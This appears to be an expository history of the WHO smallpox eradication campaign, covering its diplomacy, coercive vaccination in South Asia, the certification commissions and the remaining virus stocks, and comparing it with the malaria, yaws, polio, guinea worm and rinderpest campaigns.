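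### Persuasion without power

A vote at the World Health Assembly committed a government to little, and a delegate who supported eradication there might have no budget for it at home. In 1967 about 80% of the delegates came from health ministries, which were often politically weak. Planning departments often decided how to spend the money, and few of their officials went to Geneva.

WHO therefore had to persuade each government separately. Bunk, a history website, describes the diplomacy needed to sign "country agreements" with the many participating governments. Signing an agreement did not guarantee results. India signed one in September 1970, according to Live History India's *India's War on Smallpox*, but the searches that ended smallpox there began only three years later.

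If officials did not act, WHO staff sometimes appealed to their superiors, as far up as the head of state. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Bangladesh, where Stanley Music, an American epidemiologist, was responsible for a quarter of the country, with 25 million people. Music recalled in *The Reminiscences of Stanley I. Music, DTPH, MD* (2008) that infectious people were coming to a seasonal fair and spreading smallpox to visitors from many miles around. District officials took a share of the fair's income, and people who profited from it threatened him when he planned to report it. His superiors in Dhaka did not support him until Henderson arrived from Geneva and spoke to the political heads of the health department. Vaccinators then went into the fair and stopped the spread.

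WHO also used gentler methods. It paid for petrol, vehicle repairs and workers' daily allowances, small costs that could halt a national programme if they went unpaid. Every two or three weeks it published a report on smallpox worldwide in its *Weekly Epidemiological Record*, so health officials could see which of their neighbours still had the disease. It also held one or two international meetings a year where the heads of national programmes compared results. In a coordination game, such reports are useful even to a government that doesn't need shaming, because they are evidence that others are doing their part.

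Before 1967 WHO had only five or six medical officers working on smallpox. *Lessons and Benefits* puts the staff at 50 in 1967 and eventually at more than 100. The chapter on the campaign's operation puts it at under 30 up to the end of 1967, perhaps because it counts different kinds of staff. By that chapter's count, there were never more than 150 professionals in any year, including short-term consultants. WHO's staff had to promote and coordinate programmes in more than 50 countries, and those programmes at times employed as many as 150,000 workers.

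The headquarters unit in Geneva had just ten people, four of them secretaries. Most of its professional staff spent 50–70% of their time travelling. WHO expected everyone on the smallpox staff to spend at least a third of their time in the field, and where necessary supervisors checked this by reading employees' daily diaries. The rule helped WHO identify weak employees, some of whom it moved to other programmes.

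Field visits were useful because workers could report almost anything to a distant office. Music would count the vials of vaccine at a health post, return three weeks later, ask how many people the workers had vaccinated, and count the vials again to see whether the numbers matched.

WHO's headquarters had little more power over the organization's regional offices than over governments. The regional directors were elected and controlled their own recruitment and budgets. The African office, which covered the most countries, left smallpox to an adviser who was also responsible for tuberculosis or for all communicable diseases. In one case, the smallpox unit in Geneva spent months recruiting a well-qualified candidate, and a regional office then assigned the person to a different programme.

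Letters between Geneva and a national programme were supposed to pass through the regional office, and a reply usually took several months, if it came at all. The unit avoided this delay by exchanging copies of letters directly with field staff, and it tried to answer every request within 48 hours. When Uganda ran short of vaccine, the unit resolved the shortage within days, while a telex through the proper channels took eight or nine weeks. The direct exchange violated WHO's procedures, but field staff often said that the quick replies kept up their morale.

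### Hidden outbreaks, absent countries and wars

Persuasion was hardest where a government did not admit to having smallpox. Iran reported no cases after 1963, but the disease returned from Afghanistan in 1970 and later spread to Iraq and Syria. WHO heard about it in 1971 from one of its consultants and from staff of other international health agencies. Somalia had imported cases before 1976, and foreign embassies told WHO about them long before the government did. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the official history, describes both examples.

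Some governments did not know about outbreaks in their own countries. In 1971 an American epidemiologist watching television news noticed smallpox patients in film from the Salt Lake refugee camp in West Bengal. Neither the Indian government nor WHO had known about the outbreak. In Indonesia, local officials hid cases because they expected to be punished for failing to control the disease. Indonesia responded by offering a reward to anyone who reported a case, and most of the other endemic countries in Asia did the same. Junior staff could then earn the reward by reporting cases that a health officer had kept quiet about.

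In 1966 the People's Republic of China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam had no direct representation in WHO, and South Africa had withdrawn from its work. Portugal represented Angola and Mozambique, and Britain represented Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). Until the 1970s WHO found it difficult or impossible to communicate with any of these places about smallpox.

Smallpox was endemic in South Africa, Mozambique and Southern Rhodesia in 1967, so WHO depended on campaigns there it could barely observe. Fortunately, China had already stopped transmission by itself. If smallpox had still been spreading among China's hundreds of millions of people, WHO could not have helped until the country joined in 1972.

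Civil war disrupted the campaign in Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda and Ethiopia. Ethiopia was especially difficult because much of its population was scattered over a huge area with few roads or health services. The programme there recruited many local volunteers and used helicopters to reach remote areas. Teams contained the country's last outbreak in the Ogaden desert in August 1976, but by then fighting had driven many refugees into Somalia, and they had brought smallpox with them.

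WHO moved experienced staff and supplies from many countries to Somalia. Laboratories working with WHO found smallpox virus in 32 specimens from Somalia in 1976 and in 265 the next year. The last patient, a young man named Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in October 1977 and recovered (Indiana University Libraries, *Bangladesh*). Two countries at war had delayed eradication for more than two years after smallpox disappeared from Asia.

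### Forced vaccination in South Asia

WHO could not compel governments, but some of its staff in South Asia used force on villagers, with help from local officials and police. The historian Paul Greenough studied episodes from 1973 to 1975 in which American epidemiologists working for WHO bullied local health officials and used coercion. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* retells a 1975 case in Bihar, India, in which health officials and police raided a tribal household at midnight and vaccinated its members by force.

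Nepali Times adds that coerced vaccination was not common in South Asia or elsewhere. It may still have been routine for some teams. Global Health Chronicles, an online archive of interviews with campaign staff, includes a diary by a worker in Bangladesh who seems to have found it unremarkable. The entry, from June 1975, describes a boat trip to two outbreaks, with "many forced vaccinations and a magnificent meal".

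Music does not describe forcing anyone to be vaccinated, but he gives the fullest defence of the attitude behind doing so. He wanted everyone in an infected village vaccinated. When his workers told him they had done this, he would find that they had left out a man dying of tuberculosis or heart failure in the corner of a hut. They told him that every rule had exceptions, and he replied that from then on the only exception would be that they would "vaccinate no dead persons". A single susceptible person could keep a chain of infection going, so the rule made sense for the village, though the dying man had little to gain from it.

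Music also argued that nobody at a desk could know what fieldwork required. During a famine, his guards could earn more by harvesting rice than by watching infected houses, and his office in Dhaka refused to raise their pay. So he and a colleague invented villages, outbreaks and workers, claimed wages for them and divided the money among the real guards. One night his team also took petrol from an army train. These tricks kept the work going, but the invented outbreaks put false cases into a system that depended on honest reporting.

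More than thirty years later, Music said he would not have done anything differently. He also said nobody could work that way in Europe or America, and he described his role in Bangladesh as that of an "imperialistic dictator". This weakens his defence, since Bangladeshis had as much reason as Americans to object to such treatment.

Greenough accepts that intimidation and coercion helped contain outbreaks in the short run. But they also caused resentment among health workers and the public, and he thinks they may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns. The size of that effect is hard to judge, because the Indian government was running a coercive family planning campaign at the same time. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* reports that the family planning campaign made villagers distrust smallpox vaccinators too.

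Some of the resistance was probably avoidable. A historian quoted by Nepali Times faults the WHO programme for doing too little to explain vaccination and for offering it at hours when working people could rarely come. Officials then blamed people's hesitation on superstition. Longer hours and better explanations would have taken time that the campaign's staff thought they didn't have. But no study compares villages where teams used force with similar villages where they did not, so the campaign's overall success does not show that force was necessary.

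### Whose campaign was it?

Much of what is known about the campaign comes from the people who ran it. Henderson and Arita, who led the smallpox unit one after the other, helped write the official history, as did Frank Fenner, who chaired the commission that certified eradication. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) calls that history a diplomatic exercise that mostly describes ideas being imposed from above. It criticizes CDC-sponsored histories more strongly, for describing a few Americans who develop a method in Africa and teach it to everyone else.

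Bhattacharya and Campani criticise the official history for treating the years after 1967 as decisive, and argue that the earlier years laid the political foundations. The first World Health Assembly made smallpox a priority in 1948, and WHO's regional organisation for the Americas voted for a regional eradication effort in 1950. The Soviet proposal of 1958 came after months of private negotiation. In March of that year, the Soviet government had shown WHO officials a draft that recommended a special smallpox section at headquarters. The final version left out the recommendation, which may help to explain why so few people worked on smallpox for the next eight years.

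The two leaders of the smallpox unit disagreed about this period. In his memoir, Arita calls the years before 1967 a preparatory phase and describes active national programmes he visited in Africa and Asia. Henderson thought the campaign had struggled until the US joined. Arita also describes Candau, the director-general, defending the goal of eradication before WHO's executive board in 1966, while Henderson describes him working behind the scenes against it. Candau may have publicly defended a goal he privately doubted, so both accounts could be right.

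The other complaint is about who gets credit. Bhattacharya found that in India the central and state governments kept firm control of trials, vaccination and searches, and that foreign workers struggled to dictate terms to them. Music, by contrast, recalls that the government in Bangladesh stood aside while WHO built a parallel organisation, partly by doubling the pay of health ministry staff. The two countries probably differed because Bangladesh was a new state that had just come through a war.

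National politics could also help the campaign for reasons that had little to do with the cost of smallpox. Bhattacharya and Campani cite the historian Gilberto Hochman's work on Brazil, where the military government that seized power in 1964 wanted international recognition and could gain it by running a national eradication campaign.

*Multifaceted contributions*, a study of health workers in India, likewise objects to accounts that present the campaign as a single unified programme. It stresses that the campaign hired short-term workers from the communities it was trying to reach. When Céline Gounder, an American doctor, met former campaign staff in the 1990s, she noticed that the people telling the story were mostly white men from the US, the Soviet Union and Europe, she writes in *The improbable victory over smallpox holds lessons for health threats in 2024* (The Public's Radio). In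 2022 she went to Bangladesh to find the South Asian workers the story had left out.

The numbers mostly support these critics. Even at its busiest, WHO had about one professional for every thousand workers, and the endemic countries paid most of the cost. Countries that eliminated smallpox before 1967 did so mostly by themselves, though 31 others still had it. But WHO's small staff did work that no single country could do alone, such as testing everyone's vaccine, passing new methods between programmes and watching for smallpox across borders.

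### How a country showed that smallpox was gone

Most governments would not stop vaccinating people or asking travellers for certificates until they believed that smallpox had disappeared everywhere. Some stopped vaccinating earlier, including the US, which ended routine childhood vaccination in 1972, when the vaccine had become more dangerous to children than the disease. Many officials and scientists had never thought eradication possible, and an announcement by the people who had run the campaign would not have convinced them. The savings from ending vaccination therefore depended on proof that sceptics would accept.

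WHO had some experience of such checks from its work on mosquitoes and malaria. Outside experts could not search a whole country, so they had to rely on records that the government had compiled and test the quality of those records in the field. For smallpox, WHO also wanted the experts to be independent of both the government and WHO itself, since each had an interest in a favourable result.

The first requirement was at least two years without a case while surveillance continued. A group of scientists chose this period in 1967 without much discussion, but it proved cautious. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers had discovered outbreaks after they thought transmission had stopped, but the longest gap was 34 weeks, about a third of the required period. For smallpox to spread undetected for two years, everyone would have had to miss an unbroken chain of some 50 cases, and in practice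 there would have been hundreds.

This reasoning works for smallpox because only people with a rash spread it. It would fail for tuberculosis, which people can carry for years without symptoms.

During those two years the government prepared what WHO called a country report. It described the health service's reporting system, the last known outbreaks, the searches for hidden cases and the results of laboratory tests. In most countries, search teams tried to visit enough places to cover 20–25% of the population. They concentrated on areas with poor health services, on borders and on the villages that had reported the last cases. Other teams then revisited up to 10% of these places each month to check the searchers' work.

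Scars were a useful record of past smallpox because about 70% of the people who survived variola major in Asia had permanent pockmarks on their faces. In western Africa, where smallpox had been absent for six years and many of the campaign's staff had left, teams examined large numbers of children up to the age of 15. The oldest had been alive when smallpox was still common, so a team that found no pockmarks had probably not looked properly. The age of the youngest child with scars gave a rough date for the last smallpox in the area. Villagers usually remembered when a child had been ill, and the teams found nobody whose illness was more recent than the last reported case.

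Pockmarks were little help in detecting variola minor. In a study in Somalia, only 7% of patients had five or more facial scars a year after they recovered. In countries with this form of smallpox, teams looked for chickenpox instead. People sometimes confused the two diseases, so a health service that found most chickenpox cases would probably also have found smallpox. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested specimens from doubtful cases. They received 288 in 1974 and 4,650 in 1978, and found no smallpox virus in any taken after October 1977.

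In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person anywhere who reported a confirmed case spread from person to person. Reports came in from many countries, including France and the US, but all were false alarms. Supervisors also asked villagers whether they had heard of the reward and how much it was, so they could tell whether a search team had really visited and roughly how long ago.

### The independent commissions

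Once WHO judged a country ready, it sent an international commission, usually for no more than three or four weeks. The members read the country report, split into teams of one or two, and went to the places with the weakest records or the highest risk. They decided each day which villages and clinics to visit. At the end they could say they were satisfied, or would be if the government took further steps.

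The first commission, to South America in 1973, reached the right verdict, but its work was too poor to convince a sceptic. The Brazilian government insisted that its own secretary of public health chair it, although Brazil was the main country under review. Several other members had worked in the campaign they were judging. The commission examined the records rather superficially, and it recommended that South America go on vaccinating as before.

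WHO did better in Indonesia in 1974, when it invited Australia and Malaysia to nominate members of the commission because these countries were among those most likely to import any smallpox that Indonesia still had. Both nominees arrived doubtful. One had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought smallpox was almost certainly spreading in the slums of Jakarta. WHO welcomed their doubts, since other countries would take more notice if such people changed their minds. Julie Sulianti Saroso, a senior official in Indonesia's health ministry, told the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". The government kept to this, and later commissions expected the same freedom.

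After Indonesia, WHO rarely appointed commission members from the country under review. One exception was an Indian military doctor, whose membership allowed the commission in India to enter areas closed to foreigners.

There was little written evidence from western Africa, because surveillance had largely lapsed after 1972. The commission was still confident that six years of smallpox would not have gone unnoticed, because local health workers had noticed outbreaks of other serious diseases, such as Lassa fever, within six months, and national officials had heard of them within a year.

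WHO also needed a body that could vouch for the whole world, because each commission covered only a region. In October 1977, about two weeks before Maalin's rash appeared, 17 experts met in Geneva to decide what evidence each country should provide. Most of them later joined the Global Commission, which WHO set up early in 1978. The Commission asked for more evidence from countries where the risk was greater.

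| Countries | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Those with endemic smallpox in 1967 or later | Visit by an international commission |
| Those with weak surveillance or close to recent smallpox, such as China, Iran and Thailand | Visit by selected experts |
| Those with too little information, such as Madagascar, Vietnam and the Gulf states | Detailed report |
| All others | Signed declaration of two years without smallpox |

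WHO took special measures in 79 countries to verify that smallpox was gone. Between 1973 and 1979, 22 international commissions certified 63 of them, including many that had been free of smallpox for years but lay close to endemic countries. These commissions drew on 76 experts from 48 countries. The Global Commission judged the remaining 16 countries from other visits or reports. They included South Africa, Namibia and Southern Rhodesia, where politics made a full commission too difficult to arrange. Another 121 countries and territories sent signed declarations, which were much weaker evidence but came from places where an outbreak was unlikely to go unnoticed.

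Commissions finished their work in the Horn of Africa on 26 October 1979, exactly two years after Maalin's rash appeared. Only China and Cambodia remained. A WHO team had recently visited China, and the Global Commission accepted the evidence for both countries on 9 December. In May 1980, delegates from all 155 member states accepted the Commission's conclusions. China's information turned out to be incomplete. WHO learned only in 1984 that people there who still practised the old method of variolation had caused outbreaks in the mid-1960s. These outbreaks had ended long before the Commission's decision, so they did not affect the result.

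### What certification left open

The commissions certified that people had stopped catching smallpox, not that the virus no longer existed. They chose this narrower claim because inspectors could check whether anyone was ill but could not search every laboratory freezer in the world.

Between 1975 and 1977, WHO asked governments about laboratory stocks of the smallpox virus and identified at least 76 laboratories that kept it. By July 1978, 62 of them had destroyed their stocks or handed them over, leaving at least 14. Precautions had been light for most of the campaign, even at WHO. Patients' samples sent to Geneva went to a secretary, Celia Sands, who unpacked them at an ordinary desk in an open room, with a yearly vaccination as her protection.

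In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. She worked in the same building as a laboratory studying the virus. According to the official history, the virus reached her through an air duct, although others have disputed this. Parker died in September, and her mother caught the disease but recovered. Henry Bedson, the professor who ran the laboratory, killed himself while Parker was still ill. He had served on the commissions that certified Afghanistan and Pakistan two years earlier.

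The Global Commission treated the Birmingham outbreak like a case imported into a country that had long been free of smallpox, so the outbreak did not delay certification. But it gave laboratories a strong reason to part with their virus stocks. By the mid-1980s only two acknowledged collections remained, at the CDC in Atlanta and at a research institute in Moscow. Russia moved the Moscow collection to Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia, in 1994.

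The Soviet Union had proposed eradication and given more vaccine than any other country, but it was also secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. It continued this work after joining the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. Western governments learned the details mainly from defecting scientists, including Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the weapons programme, who left for the US in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had violated the treaty by continuing a biological weapons programme.

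The Soviet government also never told WHO about a 1971 smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, which infected ten people and killed three before it was contained. The outside world learned of it only about thirty years later. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, then said that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused it, though not everyone accepts this. Burgasov had attended the Global Commission's final meeting in December 1979. The outbreak was over by then, so the commission's verdict was still correct, but a system that depended on governments' records could not detect an outbreak that a government was determined to hide.

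Eradication was supposed to let countries end all their precautions against smallpox. Routine vaccination did end, but some governments still store vaccine in case of an attack, and in 2002 the US began vaccinating soldiers again.

The Assembly recommended in 1996 that both remaining collections be destroyed on 30 June 1999. Shortly before that date it postponed the decision, and in 2002 let the laboratories keep the virus for approved research without setting a new deadline. The US and Russia argue that scientists need live virus to develop better vaccines, drugs and tests, in case someone else has kept some. Their critics answer that researchers have had long enough and that any stock could cause another outbreak like the one in Birmingham. Both sides could cite a 2014 incident in which workers clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found forgotten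 vials of the virus from the 1950s.

In 2015 a group of WHO advisers concluded that advances in biology meant destroying the virus stocks could no longer guarantee that smallpox would never return. Both laboratories still have the virus in 2026, thirty years after the Assembly first chose a date for destroying it.

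## What other eradication campaigns show about the causes of success

Smallpox caused an obvious rash, and the campaign that eradicated it had a cheap vaccine, a dedicated budget and a capable staff. One success is not enough to show which of these mattered. Other eradication campaigns each had some of these features and lacked others. Rinderpest, a cattle disease, was eradicated, while malaria and yaws came back. Polio and guinea worm have been nearly gone for years.

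### What the campaign's leaders thought had helped

*Lessons and Benefits* lists the features of smallpox that made it easier to eradicate:

- Health authorities everywhere feared it, because it was severe and could spread in any country.
- No animal kept the virus going in nature.
- Nobody carried the virus for long after recovering.
- The rash was easy to recognise, and infected people without symptoms did not pass the disease on.
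- One attack gave practically lifelong immunity.
- The vaccine was cheap and easy to give, survived heat and protected people for years.

According to the chapter, this combination is unique among human infections, and planners knew elimination was possible because many countries had already achieved it by 1959.

The chapter gives even more space to organisation. The Intensified Programme had its own money, full-time staff and a definite end. It measured progress by smallpox cases, whereas earlier efforts had mostly counted vaccinations. From 1974 the campaign also set targets for fieldwork. Teams were to discover 75% of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case, begin containment within 48 hours of discovery, and have no new cases more than 17 days after that. Managers later added so many targets that staff could not analyse all the data, and the chapter concludes that a few closely watched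 numbers worked better.

Even so, the chapter warns that the programme "cannot serve as a template" for other campaigns, because every disease needs its own methods. That warning draws on unmatched knowledge of the campaign, but smallpox was the only successful eradication there was to study at the time.

### Yellow fever and malaria

The first attempt at worldwide eradication was against yellow fever, a viral disease that mosquitoes spread. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, began it in 1915 by attacking the mosquitoes' breeding sites. According to Miller and colleagues, transmission seemed to have stopped in the Americas by 1928, but cases reappeared, and by 1932 it was clear that the virus also had a source other than people. That source was forest monkeys, which nobody could vaccinate or isolate.

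Fred Soper, an American public health official, then tried to eradicate the mosquito from the Americas. By 1961 he had largely succeeded except in the United States, where the programme had little support. By the 1980s the mosquito was back in Central and South America. As with smallpox, countries that had eliminated the mosquito could not keep it out on their own.

WHO's malaria campaign, which ran from 1955 to 1969, relied mainly on spraying DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting. The parasite needs ten days or more to develop inside a mosquito, so spraying only had to kill most mosquitoes before they could infect anyone. If this continued for several years, the parasites already in people would die out.

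The malaria campaign had most of the organisational advantages on the official history's list. It had a large staff, a definite end and national malaria services with detailed instructions for workers at every level. Miller and colleagues put its cost at more than $2 billion, nearly seven times what the world spent on smallpox from 1967 to 1979, without adjusting for inflation. The campaign eliminated malaria from much of Europe and from parts of Asia and the Americas. In Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), cases fell from nearly three million in 1946 to fewer than 20 in 1963. But by 1969 the country had more than half a million cases again, and that year the World Health Assembly gave up trying to eradicate malaria within a fixed time.

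The usual explanation for the failure of malaria eradication is resistance. Some mosquitoes in Greece were already surviving DDT in the early 1950s, and the planners wanted to finish before such mosquitoes spread. Around 1960 the malaria parasite began to resist chloroquine, the main drug for treating patients. The smallpox virus never evolved resistance to the vaccine, so a country that failed in 1970 could try again in 1973 with a vaccine that worked just as well.

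Resistance explains only part of the malaria campaign's failure. Ceylon's epidemic began after the government had stopped spraying and let its surveillance weaken, while DDT still killed the local mosquitoes. Spraying protects a household only while the insecticide lasts on the walls, usually some months, so a country that neglected it was soon as exposed as before. Neglecting smallpox vaccination for a year, by contrast, still left a population mostly immune. In much of tropical Africa, mosquitoes bit people so often that one malaria case could lead to a hundred others, and the campaign ran little more than pilot projects there.

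Management may have made matters worse for the malaria campaign. Miller and colleagues criticize the campaign for abandoning a fairly sophisticated science of malaria control for a single simple technology. The smallpox campaign changed its methods repeatedly and left each country to adapt them. But flexibility alone probably couldn't have saved the malaria campaign in Africa. Money, staff and a deadline were not enough without a tool that kept working.

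### Yaws

Yaws is a bacterial disease of the skin and bones that mostly affects children in poor, humid parts of the tropics. A single injection of penicillin cures it. Between 1952 and 1964, WHO and UNICEF helped governments treat about 50 million people in 46 countries, and cases fell by roughly 95%.

The penicillin injection for yaws was about as simple as a smallpox vaccination, but the infection was much harder to find. Many infected people have no sores for months or years and then develop new ones that infect others. A team that treated every visible case would therefore leave the disease in the village. Penicillin also gave no lasting protection, so anyone it cured could catch yaws again.

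*Lessons and Benefits* explains that finishing the eradication of yaws would have taken repeated visits to inspect everyone in the affected areas. As cases became rare, governments and donors lost interest, and by the 1980s the disease had returned in many African countries and some in Asia. WHO launched a new eradication effort in 2012 using an oral antibiotic, but yaws is still endemic in about 15 countries.

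The effects of hidden yaws infections and donors' loss of interest are hard to separate, because the hidden infections made the last stage so long. Smallpox donors also lost interest, but a country with good surveillance had almost finished once it had no visible smallpox. Yaws might still require years of work after visible cases disappeared.

### Polio

In 1985 the countries of the Americas set out to eliminate polio, and in 1991 they succeeded. In 1988, when polio was paralysing about 350,000 children a year, the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate it worldwide by 2000. The worldwide campaign has cost more than $20 billion and reduced cases by over 99.9%. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone, with the last case of type 2 in 1999 and the last of type 3 in 2012.

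The polio campaign's main tool is a cheap vaccine that children swallow as drops. It needs no needle, but it must stay cold almost until use, each child needs at least three doses, and it works less well in some tropical areas. The official history described all these drawbacks in 1988. It also estimated that at most one infected person in a thousand becomes paralysed, but current estimates for type 1, the only wild type left, are closer to one in 200. By that ratio, the 52 cases of 2025 would represent about 10,000 infections. With smallpox, 52 cases would have meant few more than 52 infectious people, and teams could have vaccinated the people around each of them. By the time a child is paralysed, polio has usually spread well beyond the neighbours, so health workers have to vaccinate whole districts and test sewage for the virus.

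Another drawback of the drops is that they contain a live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children can pass on. This often helps by immunising other children, but where many children are unvaccinated, the virus can keep spreading and gradually regain its ability to paralyse. In April 2016 countries removed type 2 from the routine drops because the wild type 2 virus was gone. Vaccine-derived type 2 was still spreading in some places, and children born afterwards had little protection from it. It has since paralysed more than 3,000 people. The smallpox vaccine also contained a live virus, but it never started a lasting epidemic in people.

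The polio campaign also began without a plan for stopping vaccination after eradication. Miller and colleagues report that neither the Assembly nor public health experts had settled on one when the 1988 resolution passed.

Wild polio remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s (Xinhua, *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*, 2026). In 2025 it had 31, and Afghanistan had 21 (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026). Afghanistan's total for 2026 rose from 19 in late August to 42 by 23 October. Afghan officials blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan had 11 cases by the end of November (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026), bringing the two countries' combined total to at least 53, already more than in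 all of 2025. They planned to vaccinate at the same time in December, with Pakistan aiming to reach more than 45 million children.

Funding has also become less certain. In October 2025 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, said its 2026 budget would be 40% smaller because donors had cut foreign aid. That December, donors pledged $1.9 billion, leaving about $440 million of its $6.9 billion budget up to 2029 unfunded.

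Afghanistan eliminated smallpox in 1972 and Pakistan did so in 1974, so neither country is incapable of eliminating a disease. Afghanistan was largely at peace in 1972. In recent years the Taliban have restricted house-to-house polio vaccination, and gunmen in Pakistan have killed many vaccinators and the police guarding them. War also delayed the end of smallpox in Ethiopia and Somalia, but a smallpox team could protect a village for years with one visit, while polio teams must return repeatedly.

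### Guinea worm

People catch guinea worm mainly by drinking water that contains tiny water fleas carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through a burning blister, usually on the leg. If the patient cools the leg in a pond, the worm releases larvae into the water and the cycle starts again.

No vaccine or drug prevents or cures Guinea worm disease, and people do not become immune. To stop transmission, villagers filter their drinking water through cloth, health workers treat ponds with a chemical that kills the larvae, and volunteers keep patients out of the water until the worm has come out. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* (Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues) reports that cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986, when the World Health Assembly adopted the goal of elimination, to 15 in 2024. The Carter Center,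 a charity founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, leads the campaign and gives a provisional count of 10 for 2025 in *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026).

This was possible without a vaccine partly because guinea worm patients, like smallpox patients, can pass the disease on only when they have an obvious sign of it. A volunteer who finds them in time can stop them from infecting anyone. As with smallpox, health workers pay rewards for reports. In 2025 they investigated more than a million reports, nearly all within a day.

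The official history predicted in 1988 that stopping Guinea worm transmission would be reasonably easy, and that the main difficulty would be interesting donors in a disease that few people outside the affected countries had heard of. This prediction did not account for infections in animals. Since 2012 health workers have found the worm in large numbers of dogs, as well as in cats and some wild animals, and these animals put larvae back into the water. In 2023 WHO changed its definition of eradication to require that animals also be free of the worm for three years. Countries reported 664 infected animals in 2024 and, provisionally, 683 in 2025.

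Eradication may still be possible when animals carry the disease. Villagers can tie up their dogs during the months when guinea worm spreads. Cameroon, which had most of the animal infections in 2025, reported 88 from January to April 2026, compared with 250 in the same months of 2025, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026). Villagers can't do the same with the baboons that seem to sustain the worm in Ethiopia, or the small wild carnivores that carry it in South Sudan. WHO certified Cameroon free of guinea worm in 2007, but the worm returned from neighbouring Chad, and WHO declared the country endemic again in April 2026.

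By 29 May 2026, the world had only one known human case of Guinea worm disease that year, but this is a poor guide to the final total, because 2025 also had only one case by the end of May and nine more came later. The 2026 patient was a 29-year-old Ethiopian man who had probably drunk from forest ponds that baboons also used. His worm never touched any water, yet the response to his case involved visits to 3,286 households and interviews with 13,056 people.

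WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication*, a summary of the situation in 2025, concludes that eradication has been more complex and taken longer than anyone first expected. In May 2025, 39 years after its first resolution on the disease, the World Health Assembly again asked governments for political and financial support.

### Rinderpest

Rinderpest is the only other disease that people have eradicated. Its virus, a close relative of measles, infected cattle and related animals and could kill most of a herd that had no immunity. In the 1890s it killed most of the cattle in large parts of eastern and southern Africa, which caused famine.

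Around 1960 Walter Plowright, a British veterinary scientist working in Kenya, developed a cheap rinderpest vaccine that protected an animal for life with one dose. Between 1962 and 1976, African governments and foreign donors used it across much of the continent, and rinderpest almost vanished. But the disease survived in a few remote areas, governments let vaccination lapse, and in the early 1980s it spread across Africa again.

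A second African campaign began in 1986, and the European Community provided most of its outside money. In 1994 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization started a worldwide programme with a deadline of 2010. By then Jeffrey Mariner, an American veterinarian, had produced a freeze-dried version of Plowright's vaccine that lasted for weeks without refrigeration. Herders with a little training carried it on foot into places that government vets could not reach. Officials also stopped mass vaccination once an area seemed clear, so that any remaining virus would cause outbreaks they could detect. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and in 2011 the international animal health authorities declared rinderpest eradicated.

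The two African campaigns make a useful comparison because the virus was the same and the vaccine protected equally well both times. The most obvious differences are the vaccine's resistance to heat and the search for the last pockets of infection. These resemble the changes that the smallpox campaign made after 1967. But they came together, along with new money and a worldwide plan, so the comparison does not show how much each one contributed.

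Rinderpest also helps clarify what "no animal reservoir" means. The virus infected wild buffalo and antelope, but it died out among them once the cattle around them were immune. Animals prevent eradication only if they can keep an infection going on their own and the campaign cannot reach them.

### Which features mattered?

The table compares the six campaigns on the three biological features that vary most among them. "Lasting protection" means one treatment usually protects for years.

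| Disease | International campaign | Animals keep it going | Spreads without obvious signs | Lasting protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 1959–1979 | No | No | Yes | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest | 1962–2011 | Not without cattle | Sometimes, in mild strains | Yes | Eradicated |
| Malaria | 1955–1969 | No, but mosquitoes spread it | Yes | No | Abandoned |
| Yaws | 1952–1964 | None known then | Yes | No | Returned |
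| Polio | 1988– | No | Yes | No, several doses | Endemic in two countries |
| Guinea worm | 1986– | Yes, mainly dogs | No | No | 10 human cases in 2025 |

Two features seem necessary for eradication, almost by definition. The infection must have no refuge beyond the campaign's reach, such as the forest monkeys that harbored yellow fever. The campaign must have a method that can stop transmission everywhere and keep working until the last country has finished, which DDT could not do. It also needs a way to find the remaining infections, though this need not be as easy as spotting the smallpox rash.

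The absence of hidden infections made smallpox much easier to eradicate, but the polio campaign has shown that this feature is not strictly necessary. Wild poliovirus types 2 and 3 were eradicated even though they spread silently, but this took decades of repeated vaccination. A heat-stable vaccine is also helpful rather than essential, since polio vaccinators have kept their drops cold in some of the hottest and poorest places on earth.

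It is harder to tell whether lasting protection is necessary or only helpful. Both eradicated diseases had a vaccine that gave lasting protection with one dose, and none of the other four diseases in the table had an equivalent. This is the clearest pattern in the table, but it rests on only two successes. The guinea worm campaign has reduced cases by more than 99.99% without a vaccine. If it eradicates the disease, it will show that lasting protection is helpful but not necessary.

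Universal fear does not seem necessary either. Hardly anyone in a rich country worries about guinea worm, and rinderpest did not make people ill. Cattle owners had a direct reason to cooperate because they wanted to save their animals. Fear also did not guarantee success. People feared malaria in every country that had it, but the global campaign to eradicate it failed.

The organisational features are the hardest to judge. The malaria campaign had dedicated money, full-time staff and a definite end, so these cannot be sufficient for success. They may still be necessary, since smallpox eradication made slow progress without them before 1967. But the 1967 programme brought money, staff, vaccine testing and better measurement at nearly the same time, and the bifurcated needle soon afterwards. Nobody ran a comparable programme with the staff but without the needle, so it is hard to tell how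 much each contributed.

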